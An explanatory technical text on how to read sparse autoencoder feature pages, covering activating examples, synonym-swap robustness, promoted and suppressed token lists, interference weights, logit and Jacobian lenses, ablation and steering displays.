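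Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few features active at once tend to learn letter features with high specificity and low sensitivity, while SAEs with many active features tend to do the opposite. An SAE whose features have unusually consistent top examples may therefore miss more of the cases those features seem to cover than an SAE with less consistent examples.

### Changing one word

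A feature that is active on an excerpt might not be active on a slight rewording of it. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on short texts, most under 30 tokens. A language model rewrote each text 50 times, replacing one word with a synonym each time. The team then compared which features were most active at the end of the text before and after each replacement.

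When one word was replaced with a synonym, between 66% and 73% of the most active features stayed in that group across five combinations of model and SAE. The rest dropped out, which is a lot for a change that barely affects the meaning. But the few features with the highest activations, which the team tracked individually, never switched off, so most of the turnover is probably among features with moderate or weak activations. This is another reason to trust the upper intervals of a feature page more than the lower ones, and to be careful with claims that rely on a complete list of the features active on one text.

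By deliberately changing one token, Li and colleagues could switch off most of the features they targeted, with little effect on the model's own activations. So if someone is trying to hide a concept in a text, an inactive feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### Can people predict activations from examples?

A reader who correctly understands a feature from its page should be able to predict how active it will be on new inputs. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, ran a small test of this with two SAE features from image models, one for branches and one for water. Sixteen people saw images that strongly activate a feature, wrote down what they thought it responded to, and then predicted its activation, from 0 to 2, on patches of other images.

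Most participants named the right concept, but their predictions correlated only moderately with the real activations, averaging 0.51 for the branches feature and 0.63 for the water feature. Participants also differed a good deal, especially on water. A language model that did the same task from written descriptions of the patches scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water.

Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature anywhere. Only seven of the 16 participants correctly marked all or nearly all of these as zero, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. The other nine roughly understood the concept but not its limits. Some may have expected a "water" feature to be active on anything that looked like water, which is the same mistake as assuming that a "starts with S" feature is active on every word beginning with S.

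The study is too small to show how well people read feature pages in general. It covers only two features, which are easy to name and seem better than average. The language model's average score over many features was at most 0.43 in all 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset, although it used a finer scale there. The study also had no group that made predictions without seeing the examples, so it cannot show how much the examples helped. Most participants could name the feature but far fewer could identify its limits, so the study does separate two abilities that are easy to confuse.

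### Testing an interpretation with new text

A reader can find those limits for a text feature by writing sentences and running them through the model and the SAE. This is a small, manual version of what Tian and colleagues did, and their results suggest how to do it.

The test sentences should include a few words before the word meant to activate the feature. In about 30% of Tian and colleagues' generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the target, and these texts failed to activate the feature more often than the rest. The sentences should also vary the wording, because a feature that is active on "coffee" but not on "espresso" responds to the word rather than the drink. Some sentences should be near misses, such as one containing "coffin" for a coffee feature, so that the set tests specificity as well as sensitivity.

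When the feature is inactive on a sentence that seems to fit, the other features active on the same token can help show why. If one of them is a narrower feature, as with "short", absorption is a likely explanation, and the original interpretation may need only an exception. If none of them is relevant, the interpretation is more likely to be wrong.

A few successful tests are weaker evidence than they seem. If a feature is active on ten sentences out of ten, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, since a feature with that sensitivity would be active on all ten about 5% of the time. Thirty out of thirty raises the lower limit to about 90%. Both calculations assume the sentences are a fair sample of the concept, which is optimistic when one person wrote them all.

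A reader's own test sentences are also limited by what the reader already believes. Someone who had seen only the Quora examples for neuron 221 would have written questions about songs, and the neuron might well have responded strongly to every one. Without examples from another corpus, they would have had no reason to try a sentence about an air battle or a man taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. A reader therefore needs both to write test sentences and to look at examples from another corpus.

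## What do the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens mean?

The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens on a feature page come from the model's weights alone. They don't depend on a choice of corpus, so they avoid the problem that made BERT's neuron 221 look like three different neurons. However, most of the numbers used to produce the lists are noise.

### From a feature direction to a number for each token

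In the one-layer model, the route from a feature to the output is short enough to write as a single product. For feature i, Bricken and colleagues compute:

logit weights of feature i = dᵢ · W_down · π · L · W_unembed

Each factor is one step along the route:

- dᵢ is the feature's direction, a vector of 512 numbers, one for each neuron.
- W_down is the matrix that compresses the MLP's 512 numbers to 128. The product so far is what one unit of the feature adds to the model's final vector.
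- π subtracts the mean of the 128 numbers from each of them. This is the first half of layer normalisation (layer norm), the step just before the output.
- L multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a fixed factor. It stands in for the second half of layer norm, which divides the vector by its standard deviation and then rescales each entry by a learned amount.
- W_unembed is the unembedding, which turns the 128 numbers into one number for every token in the vocabulary.

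L is approximate because it uses fixed factors. The actual standard deviation depends on the whole final vector, including what attention and the current token have contributed, so it changes from one text to the next. Fixed factors give each feature a single list for all texts, but the list has some error for each text.

A logit weight is the effect of one unit of activation on one token's logit. The effect at a particular place in a text is the weight multiplied by the feature's activation there. A weight of 0.5 adds 3 to the logit where the activation is 6, and nothing where the feature is inactive.

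Only differences between a feature's weights are meaningful, because adding the same number to every logit cancels out in the softmax. The team therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted each feature's weights so that their median is zero. Most tokens are unrelated to any given feature, so the median token is a sensible reference. The team also left out tokens that rarely occur in text.

### A worked example

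Suppose a model has no layer norm, a vocabulary of five tokens, and a final vector of two numbers instead of 128. One unit of a feature adds (2, −1) to the final vector. The raw weight for each token is the dot product of (2, −1) with that token's unembedding vector. Token 1's unembedding vector is (1.5, −0.5), so its raw weight is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 3.5.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Raw weight | Weight after the shift |
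|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | (1.4, −0.6) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | (−0.3, 0.4) | −1 | −1.1 |

The median raw weight is 0.1, so the shift subtracts 0.1 from each weight. The page for this feature would list tokens 1 and 2 as promoted and token 5 as suppressed.

At an activation of 0.5, the feature raises token 1's logit by 1.7 relative to token 3's, which multiplies the odds of token 1 against token 3 by e^1.7, or about 5.5. The odds of token 1 against token 2 hardly change, because the two tokens' weights differ by only 0.1.

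A token's probability can change even if its weight is zero. If all five tokens start at 20%, the feature raises tokens 1 and 2 to about 41% and 39%, and token 3 falls to under 8% although its weight is zero. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the other tokens lose whatever the promoted tokens gain. If the promoted tokens start out very unlikely, the loss is too small to notice.

The example also shows why some weights in a list serve no purpose. Suppose the ideal feature would promote tokens 1 and 2 and affect the other three equally. To affect tokens 3 and 4 equally, it would have to add a vector (a, b) with a + b = 0. To affect tokens 3 and 5 equally, it would need 5a = b. The only vector that meets both conditions is (0, 0), which promotes nothing. Every useful feature in this small model must therefore have side effects on some of the other tokens. In the real model, 128 numbers determine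 the weights for the whole vocabulary, so the same problem occurs on a larger scale.

### Interference in the Arabic feature's weights

In a histogram of the logit weights of A/1/3450, the Arabic-script feature, nearly all tokens form a large heap centred on zero. A much smaller group of Arabic characters and tokens that help to spell them lies far to the right.

Some of those tokens look like nonsense. Computers store most Arabic letters as two bytes, and the first is often \xd8 or \xd9, so these are among the tokens that the feature promotes most. This fits the examples, where the feature is typically active on the last token of a letter and the first byte of another letter is likely to follow. The dictionary's Hebrew features are split in a similar way. The main one promotes \xd7, the first byte of most Hebrew letters, and another, A/1/1016, is active on \xd7 and predicts the bytes that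 complete the letter.

Bricken and colleagues interpret the many weights near zero as interference, which arises only because many features and tokens have to share a few dimensions. If they are right, a perfect version of the model would set all these small weights to zero.

Interference can make a list misleading because a feature's page always shows a top ten, whether or not the tokens mean anything. If a vocabulary had 50,000 tokens and a feature's weights were normally distributed noise, about a dozen tokens would lie more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance, enough to fill the promoted list. The histogram is the best safeguard against this, because a separate group on the right, as in the Arabic feature, is much less likely to arise by chance than a list of ten tokens.

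Lists of suppressed tokens should be read even more carefully. The Arabic feature's histogram has no matching group on the left, so its most suppressed tokens are probably just the lower end of the main distribution.

The gap is less clear for the base64 feature A/1/2357. Its base64 tokens also form a group on the right, but the group merges gradually into the bulk of the tokens. A string of Arabic bytes is useful only for writing Arabic script, while "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. Bricken and colleagues suggest that it makes sense for the model to promote ambiguous tokens like "fr" cautiously, since they may already be fairly likely for other reasons. A reader can't find a cut-off between real effects and interference in this feature, so they have to judge the middle of the list token by token.

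### The same feature in two models

Training a second model from a different random start can test whether the heap of weights is noise. If both models learn the same feature, the weights that serve a purpose should match across the models, but those that arise only from how each model happened to pack its features together should not.

The Arabic feature's counterpart in transformer B, B/1/1334, is active on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between the two features' logit weights is only 0.23. In a scatter plot of the two sets of weights, the Arabic tokens cluster at the top right, where both weights are high, and the remaining tokens form a round cloud in the middle.

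The correlation can be this low even when the two models agree completely on which tokens have the largest weights. If 1% of tokens had weights 5.5 standard deviations above the rest in both models, and everything else were independent noise, the correlation across the whole vocabulary would be only about 0.23, because the other 99% of tokens dominate it.

A more extreme case is a pair of features for citations of the journal *PLOS ONE*, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321. Both are active mostly on "pone" in strings such as "@pone.0082392", and they predict the full stop that follows. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models, and a single token has almost no influence on a correlation across a whole vocabulary, so the negative sign comes from the interference.

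Interference can persist because it usually affects tokens that are already very unlikely. If a token has a probability of one in ten million, a feature that adds 3 to its logit raises the probability to about two in a million, which barely worsens the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues point out that attention, other features or the direct route from the current token to the output may already have made such tokens unlikely.

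To compare features by their practical effect, the team multiplied each feature's activation at a token by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. This measure excludes tokens that never follow the feature. It showed that features active in the same places in both models also helped predict the same tokens, so the weak agreement between their full lists of weights had been misleading.

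Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced both patterns in a toy network that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. They knew the right answer for this network, because ideally each input would affect only its own output. The histogram of its effective weights had a heap around zero and a smaller group on the right, which contained the weights whose removal would harm the network. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the other weights were unrelated between the copies. They needed a more elaborate network to imitate the base64 feature, in which useful weights and interference overlap. They describe the note as very preliminary, and a toy network can show that interference would produce these patterns, but not that it did so in the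 2023 model.

### Large weights that do nothing, or do harm

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference directly in a trained language model, a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a final vector of 256 numbers. They took its features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns features by predicting the MLP's output from its input.

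They scored each weight in two ways. A weight's effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it. For a weight w from a feature to a token, the first is:

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of [s² p(1 − p)]

Here s is the feature's activation, p is the probability that the model gives the token, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. A weight's size alone is a poor guide to its effect, because the effect also depends on s and p. At equal activations, a weight of 1 on a token whose probability is usually 0.3 has more than 200 times the effect of a weight of 3 on a token whose probability is usually 0.0001.

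Their clearest case of interference is between two tokens and involves no learned features. Along the direct route from the current token to the output, the largest weight of the token "IN" promotes "utions". In the model's training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes any prediction it affects worse. A badly learned dictionary can't explain this, because the direct route doesn't use one. The model also has no layer norm, which rules out errors from approximating it.

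Feature lists can go either way:

- The largest weights of one feature for Chinese text are on the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and they help the model. Its most suppressed tokens include " European" and " fran", which also makes sense.
- A feature active mainly at the ends of words in European languages, especially French, has Arabic-script tokens at the top of its list. Those weights are ineffective or harmful.

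A reader who took the second list at face value would have concluded that the feature was related to Arabic. Sorting the tokens by effectiveness moves the Arabic ones down. Some misleading entries remain because some harmful weights are also quite effective, though most highly effective weights help.

A feature's dataset examples and its token lists are useful checks on each other. When the examples are French and the promoted tokens are Arabic, the most likely explanation in a small model is interference, and a reader can test this by checking how often those tokens follow the examples.

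### Reading the lists together with the examples

Among the base64 features in A/1, A/1/2357 is active mostly on letters and A/1/2364 mostly on single digits. The lists explain why a model would need to tell letters and digits apart in a string that is close to random, which is not obvious from the examples alone.

The two features promote nearly the same tokens, but A/1/2364 has much lower weights for digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokeniser, which joins two digits in a row into one token. It splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", and never produces "8" followed by "9". If the current token is a single digit, the next one can't be a digit, so the model predicts better by lowering the odds of all digits. The difference between the two lists shows how distinguishing digits from letters improves the model's predictions.

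The clue to the third feature, A/1/1544, came from its dataset examples. The feature responds particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. The team then decoded its top examples and found that they contained stretches of ordinary ASCII text (plain letters, digits and punctuation). Base64 decodes in groups of four characters and an excerpt can start in the middle of a group, so the team had to look for the stretch that gave the most readable characters. That search could have turned up readable text by luck, but it found none in the top examples for the other two features.

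All three features promote plausible base64 tokens because their decoder directions are similar. Their encoder rows, which determine when each feature is active, are less similar. Similar token lists are therefore weak evidence that two features are active on the same text.

Sometimes the list of promoted tokens helps explain why a feature is active on what looks like an odd mixture of examples. A/0/341 is most active on "the" in mathematical writing, but it is also active on "special" and "this". These words are hard to describe as a category. The feature's promoted tokens include "denominator" and "latter", which suggest a simpler description, that it predicts the rest of a noun phrase in mathematical text after words like these. Bricken and colleagues argue that every feature in a one-layer model can be described both by the input that activates it and by the output it produces.

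The lists can also show how features connect across successive tokens. In A/0, feature 207 is active on words in capitals and feature 358 on underscores. Each makes the other's kind of token more likely, so the two can alternate through a variable name such as "ARRAY_MAX_VALUE". A base64 feature can reactivate itself by promoting tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which activate it if they appear. These features fit together because the text they come from has these patterns, not because the model learned them as a group.

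### Whether the listed effects occur in practice

A logit weight is a calculation about what a feature would do with everything else held fixed. Bricken and colleagues give three ways in which it could exaggerate what the feature really does:

1. The weights may be so small that, even after multiplication by the activation, they have no noticeable effect.
2. The feature may be active only where other features make the promoted tokens extremely unlikely.
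3. The fixed factors in L may be a poor approximation of layer norm.

The team's main check was ablation, which deals with all three at once because the rest of the model runs normally. They ran a text through the model as far as the MLP and calculated the feature's activation at every token. They then subtracted that activation times the feature's direction from the MLP's activations, replacing x with x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ, and ran the rest of the model. This leaves the rest of x unchanged, including whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

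The feature page shows the result as coloured underlines. One colour marks tokens that the model predicts worse without the feature, and another marks tokens that it predicts better without it. The underline appears on the token whose prediction changed, not the one on which the feature was active. For example, if a feature is active on the second word and helps to predict the third, the second word is shaded orange and the third is underlined.

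In one short text where feature A/1/3450 is active on every token, removing it made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting a full stop. In other excerpts, where the feature was about half as active, it still helped, but less. The only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts, as might be expected of a feature that promotes Arabic letters.

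Underlines can also show whether an odd-looking activation is a mistake. The DNA feature A/1/2937 is active on the characters "'-" in "5'-TCT", which a simple test for DNA would count as an error because they are not DNA letters. But the activation is useful. Biologists write "5'-" before a DNA sequence, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

The ablation underlines cover only the tokens that occur in the text. They can confirm that the Arabic feature helps where Arabic follows, but they don't show which other tokens became more likely when the feature was removed, so they can be used to check the token lists but not to replace them. Liu and Deng's *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that in larger models, too, removing a feature with a coherent list usually changes its top token far more than removing a comparable feature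 without one.

The team also checked their interpretation by sampling text with the feature held at a high value, which they call pinning and others call steering. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and set A/1/3450 to the highest activation they had observed. The model then produced text that matched their interpretation of A/1/3450 as an Arabic script feature.

Pinning shows that the feature can cause the effect in its list. It is weaker evidence about the feature's usual role, because a list of numbers would not normally activate an Arabic feature, let alone at its maximum. Pinning can't rule out the second of the three problems, since the features that usually compete with this one are absent.

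A list of weights can also understate what a part of the model does. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons" in GPT-2, which add vectors that have almost no direct effect on the logits through the unembedding. Their token lists would be almost flat, but they change the length of the final vector, so layer norm scales all the logits up or down together. This makes the model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first. The lists miss this effect because the factors in L are fixed. A flat list therefore doesn't prove that a feature does nothing, and ablation is the better test.

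### Predicting tokens that the label-writer had not seen

These checks cover a few features in detail. To test whether token lists make sense for features in general, Bricken and colleagues had Claude write a short description of each feature. Claude then judged, from the description alone, whether each of 100 tokens could plausibly come next after the feature was active. Half the tokens were random, and the other half ranked roughly 10th to 60th in the feature's list of promoted tokens.

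The features' token lists fit their descriptions better than the neurons' lists did. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

Claude had seen the feature's top ten promoted tokens as well as its examples when it wrote the descriptions, so the result does not cleanly test whether the examples alone predict the token list. Someone who knows that a list begins with "AGT" and "GCC" can guess what comes later without reading any examples. The test shows that the rest of the list is consistent with the top ten and the examples together.

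In another respect, the test understates the quality of some descriptions. The *PLOS ONE* feature has only one promoted token that matters, so all 50 of the tokens that count as correct would be interference, and even a perfect description would score about 50%. Features that promote only a few tokens therefore lower the average score, however good their descriptions are.

On the token lists, features from the model with shuffled weights had a median score of 50%, against 74% for A/1, because random weights after the MLP would not systematically turn a feature for "span" into a prediction of words that follow "span". In a separate test, Claude used the descriptions to predict where each feature would be active. The shuffled model's features, many of which are active on a single token, had a higher median score than A/1's in that test.

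## Do the token lists still hold in models with many layers?

A feature in the middle of a large model affects the output in two ways. Its direction stays in the token's vector until the unembedding, where it raises some logits and lowers others. Later layers also respond to the feature, which changes the logits further. The one-layer model has no later layers, so its token lists cover nearly all of a feature's effect on the output. The token lists for larger models still include only the first effect.

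### What the formula leaves out

In a model with many layers, each layer reads a running vector for every token, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Many public SAEs learn their features from this stream, so a feature's direction already has the right number of entries for the unembedding. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes pages that show each feature's top positive and negative logits. The calculation behind such lists is a single product:

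w = d · W_unembed

A feature's logit weights are calculated by applying the unembedding to the feature's direction. This is a form of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a model's internal vectors from before the last layer. Some researchers apply the final layer norm to the direction first. That rescales the direction by its own size instead of the size of the whole internal vector, so the result can rank tokens but can't show how far a logit will move.

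Suppose that for each small unit of d, the later layers add a further vector g to the stream. The total effect on the logits is then:

(d + g) · W_unembed

The token list leaves out g, the later layers' response to the feature. For example, a model's final vector might have two numbers, with unembedding vectors of (1, 0) for token X and (0, 1) for token Y. A feature with direction (1, 0) has a weight of 1 on X and 0 on Y, so its page would show X as the promoted token. But if the later layers respond by adding (−0.9, 0.5), the total is (0.1, 0.5), and the feature mainly promotes Y.

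Attention can also carry a feature's effect to later tokens, whose predictions the list doesn't cover. Features near the end of a model pass through few later layers, so g is usually small and the list is a fair guide. The list is less reliable for features in earlier layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the logit lens's failure at middle layers well documented, and a survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), warns that accuracy may drop in models that represent the same information in different directions at different layers.

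### What the shape of the weights shows

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, most features have a roughly bell-shaped histogram of logit weights with a few outliers, much like the Arabic feature's. The outliers on the right are often related words, while those on the left are usually meaningless. Other features have histograms of a different shape:

- Some have a thick tail on the right. These promote a recognisable set of tokens, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs in one tense. The most extreme cases promote only a few tokens, such as closing brackets.
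- Some lean to the left, which suggests that they suppress a set of tokens.
- Some have two humps. These promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the other half, according to whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter.

The spread, skewness (how lopsided they are) and kurtosis (how thick the tails are) of the weights are enough to sort features in this way. The boundaries are blurry, especially between features that suppress a set of tokens and those that split the vocabulary in two. A bell-shaped distribution with no meaningful outliers suggests that the feature has no clear direct effect, although it may still act through later layers.

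A top-ten list is a poor summary of a feature whose histogram has two humps, because it shows only ten tokens from a group of tens of thousands. Feature 4467 in this layer is hard to interpret from its page. When its histogram plots tokens with and without a leading space separately, the two groups are distinct, and the feature clearly promotes tokens without the space. Feature 89's list suggests that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but its histogram shows that it promotes capitalised tokens of many kinds.

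A reader who has a guess about which set of tokens a feature promotes can test it by going down the full ranking of tokens. A running score rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it, so a high peak means that the set is concentrated near the top. The reader has to choose the set before running the test, and overlapping sets can make the result ambiguous. For example, feature 18006 scores highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which are often the same words in English.

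Occasionally a feature's most promoted and most suppressed tokens both make sense. Feature 2896 promotes "Mr" and some men's names, and its ten most suppressed tokens mostly relate to women. It often activates on punctuation after "he" or "his". This is a plausible case of a feature that suppresses a set of tokens, but its histogram doesn't lean to the left, so a search based only on histogram shape would have missed it.

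### Lists that name the input

In early layers, a readable list may describe the word the model has just read rather than the word it will write next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often this happens in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They scored 100 random features from every layer in two ways, both based on the top 20 tokens in each feature's list.

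The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in its token list. For the output score, the model is given the neutral opening "In my experience," and the feature's activation is raised sharply. The score is roughly the resulting rise in probability of whichever listed token the model ranked highest.

In the first half of the model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Features in between score low on both, so their token lists match neither the text that activates them nor the text they produce.

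A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model has a token list of variants of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When the team steered with it at high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". The list shows the word that the feature detects, and later layers use that detection to predict what follows.

One likely reason for such lists is that some models, including GPT-2, use the same table of vectors to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. In these models, a direction that only records the current word also has a large output weight for that word.

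A feature with an output score near zero can still have an effect, but not on the listed tokens. At medium strength, the "primary" feature led the model to write about a teacher teaching someone's son. Arad and colleagues count this as no steering effect, but it looks like a weaker form of the same association with schools.

A few features score highly on both measures, and their lists mix the two kinds of token. One feature's list starts with forms of "contact" and has "lenses" further down. Steering with that feature produces "lenses", so the word most relevant to the output isn't at the top of the list.

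### When later layers erase an effect

A later layer can also remove what an earlier one wrote. *PatchLens* (2026) gives this as a general warning about the logit lens: a token that ranks highest at layer 10 may not survive to the output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. Its attention layers each have eight heads, which are separate units that carry information between tokens. The team followed the output of one head in the first layer, L0H2, using the projection ratio:

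PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

If b is the head's output and a is the residual stream, the ratio measures how much of the output remains in the stream. A value of 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

1. L0H2 adds its output to the stream, and the ratio rises from about 0 to about 1.
2. The ratio stays near 1 through the rest of the first layer and all of the second, so later parts of the model can use the information.
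3. In the third layer, six of the eight heads write in roughly the opposite direction. Together they remove about 91% of the output.
4. After that layer's attention step, the ratio is only 0.12.

To check that the six heads were responding to L0H2, the team hid that head's output from them but left it in the stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention step then stayed at 0.91.

Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the unembedding, just as a feature page does with a feature's direction. It assigns L0H2 a large effect, most of which the six erasing heads then cancel. On 30 samples of training text, the direct effects of L0H2 and of those heads had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasure removed about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

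The team then wrote prompts on which direct attribution would be misleading, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct attribution suggests that head L0H2 helps the model choose "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated passages, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so it can't have been using the cupboard sentence. The same replacement strongly affected the other heads with large direct effects.

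L0H2's output also happens to align with "State", "Church" and a double underscore. A feature representing this output would probably have these unrelated tokens near the top of its list, and a reader might look for a theme in them.

The example concerns one attention head in a small model, so it doesn't show how often erasure affects SAE features. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a component on prompts with different correct answers, and measuring its indirect effects as well as its direct one. For a feature, ablation measures both kinds of effect.

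### Including the later layers in the list

Instead of ignoring the later layers, researchers can average their effect and include it in the calculation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in 2026, does this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that says how each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at one layer and token, and the output is the final vector at that token or a later one. The method averages these matrices over token positions and a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. Applied to a feature's direction, the new list is:

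w = d · J · W_unembed

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this becomes the ordinary list. The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens can find readable words when the logit lens doesn't. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens is noisy too. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to rank tokens by how well they match a direction, and reports both ends of the ranking.

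Averaging over prompts shows what a direction tends to make the model output, but it can miss effects that depend on context. A Jacobian also describes only small changes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bias that this linear approximation introduces.

Some features may have no good list of words. A feature for line length, for instance, could affect the model's computation without making any particular word more likely. In the Claude models, combinations of up to 25 of the lens's word directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

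### Labels based on what a feature causes

Most automatic labels come from text that activates a feature, so they may be wrong about the feature's effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of evidence for a label: activating examples, the token list, and the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature. They had a language model write a description from each source, then tested every description in two ways.

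In the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, and did the same for two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

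For features from the residual stream of Gemma 2, descriptions based on examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for those based on token lists and 55% for those based on measured changes. Descriptions based on examples usually did better on the input test. Giving the describing model both examples and token lists raised the input score to 67%, about ten points above examples alone, so the lists also contain useful information about inputs. Descriptions based on token lists did worse on the output test in early layers and improved in later ones.

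The team also compared two descriptions, one from examples and one from the list, for each of 100 features:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Much the same | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The list suggests a broader concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so bad labels alone don't explain the mismatches. In one case, the two sides complement each other. The feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label that mentioned only business would mislead someone who wanted to use the feature to steer the model.

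Token lists can also help find examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features for which Neuronpedia had no activating text, and built prompts from the features' output tokens and descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. Nearly three quarters of the successes came from prompts with just a start marker and one other token. Such prompts show that a feature can activate, but give little evidence of whether it ever does so in ordinary text.

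### Choosing features to steer

The same distinction matters for steering, because a feature whose examples fit a concept perfectly may do little to make the model write about that concept. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, using 1,000 concept-feature pairs from two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The score combines how well the text includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction.

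| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Putting the request in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's main claim, a two- to threefold improvement, compares the third row with the first. Compared with the team's own repeat of the experiment, the gain is about 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Output scores clearly help, but part of the larger figure comes from differences between the two runs. Filtering also removed about 60% of the features in the random sample at a threshold of only 0.01, so someone who wants a particular concept may have no suitable feature left.

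*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing features by their activation statistics alone gives worse steering than is possible. Readers browsing feature pages can use the examples to find candidates, but it is worth steering with each one before relying on it.

### What steering displays show

Steering can also be used to visualise a feature, by showing the model's ordinary answer beside its steered one. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues held it at 10 times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Holding the transport infrastructure feature at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge in an answer that otherwise had none.

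The team had interpreted these features only from the text that activated them. The steered outputs matched those interpretations on prompts where the features were normally inactive. This is evidence for the interpretations, because the way the team chose them did not guarantee a match.

A feature for errors in code is a more informative example because the team steered it in both directions. With a large positive value, the model invented an error message for code that had no bug. With a large negative value, it predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug. When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly, though this result depended on the details of the prompt. A feature that only made words like "error" more common would probably not have all these effects.

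Neither experiment shows what the features do at ordinary strengths. Setting the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum in the sample gives the later layers a vector unlike those they normally process, and their response may not be proportional. The model might hardly react to a normal activation but change abruptly at a higher one, or stop producing coherent text. A feature for "hair" in Gemma 2 produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair at a moderate strength, but only the word "hair" repeated at a high one.

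A good steering display would show the effects of several strengths, including some that occur in real text, and compare them with the effects of random features at similar strengths. Models are more sensitive to some directions than others, so using equal multiples of the maximum does not make the comparison fair. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

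### EffectVis

Reading steered text is slow, and a reader who expects bridges will notice bridges. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use the feature dictionary itself to summarise the changes. For each of 16,384 features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they:

1. generated 896 short texts of 32 tokens while steering with the feature
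2. ran the texts back through the model and the SAE to get the average activation of every feature
3. subtracted the averages for texts from the unsteered model.

The result is a list of the features that become more or less active in the text the model writes. EffectVis, an interactive display, puts these lists on a canvas beside ordinary feature pages. For any feature, a reader can look up which features it makes more active, which features make it more active, and which have similar directions. Selecting a feature highlights it wherever else it appears on the canvas.

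Chalnev and colleagues' main example is feature 12904, which activates on months. Steering with it produces the digits of years. A closer look at its examples shows why this happens. The feature activates only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Another feature activates on "say" and increases one that activates on "hello". They call the month feature a cherry-picked example, so it doesn't show how common such clear relationships are.

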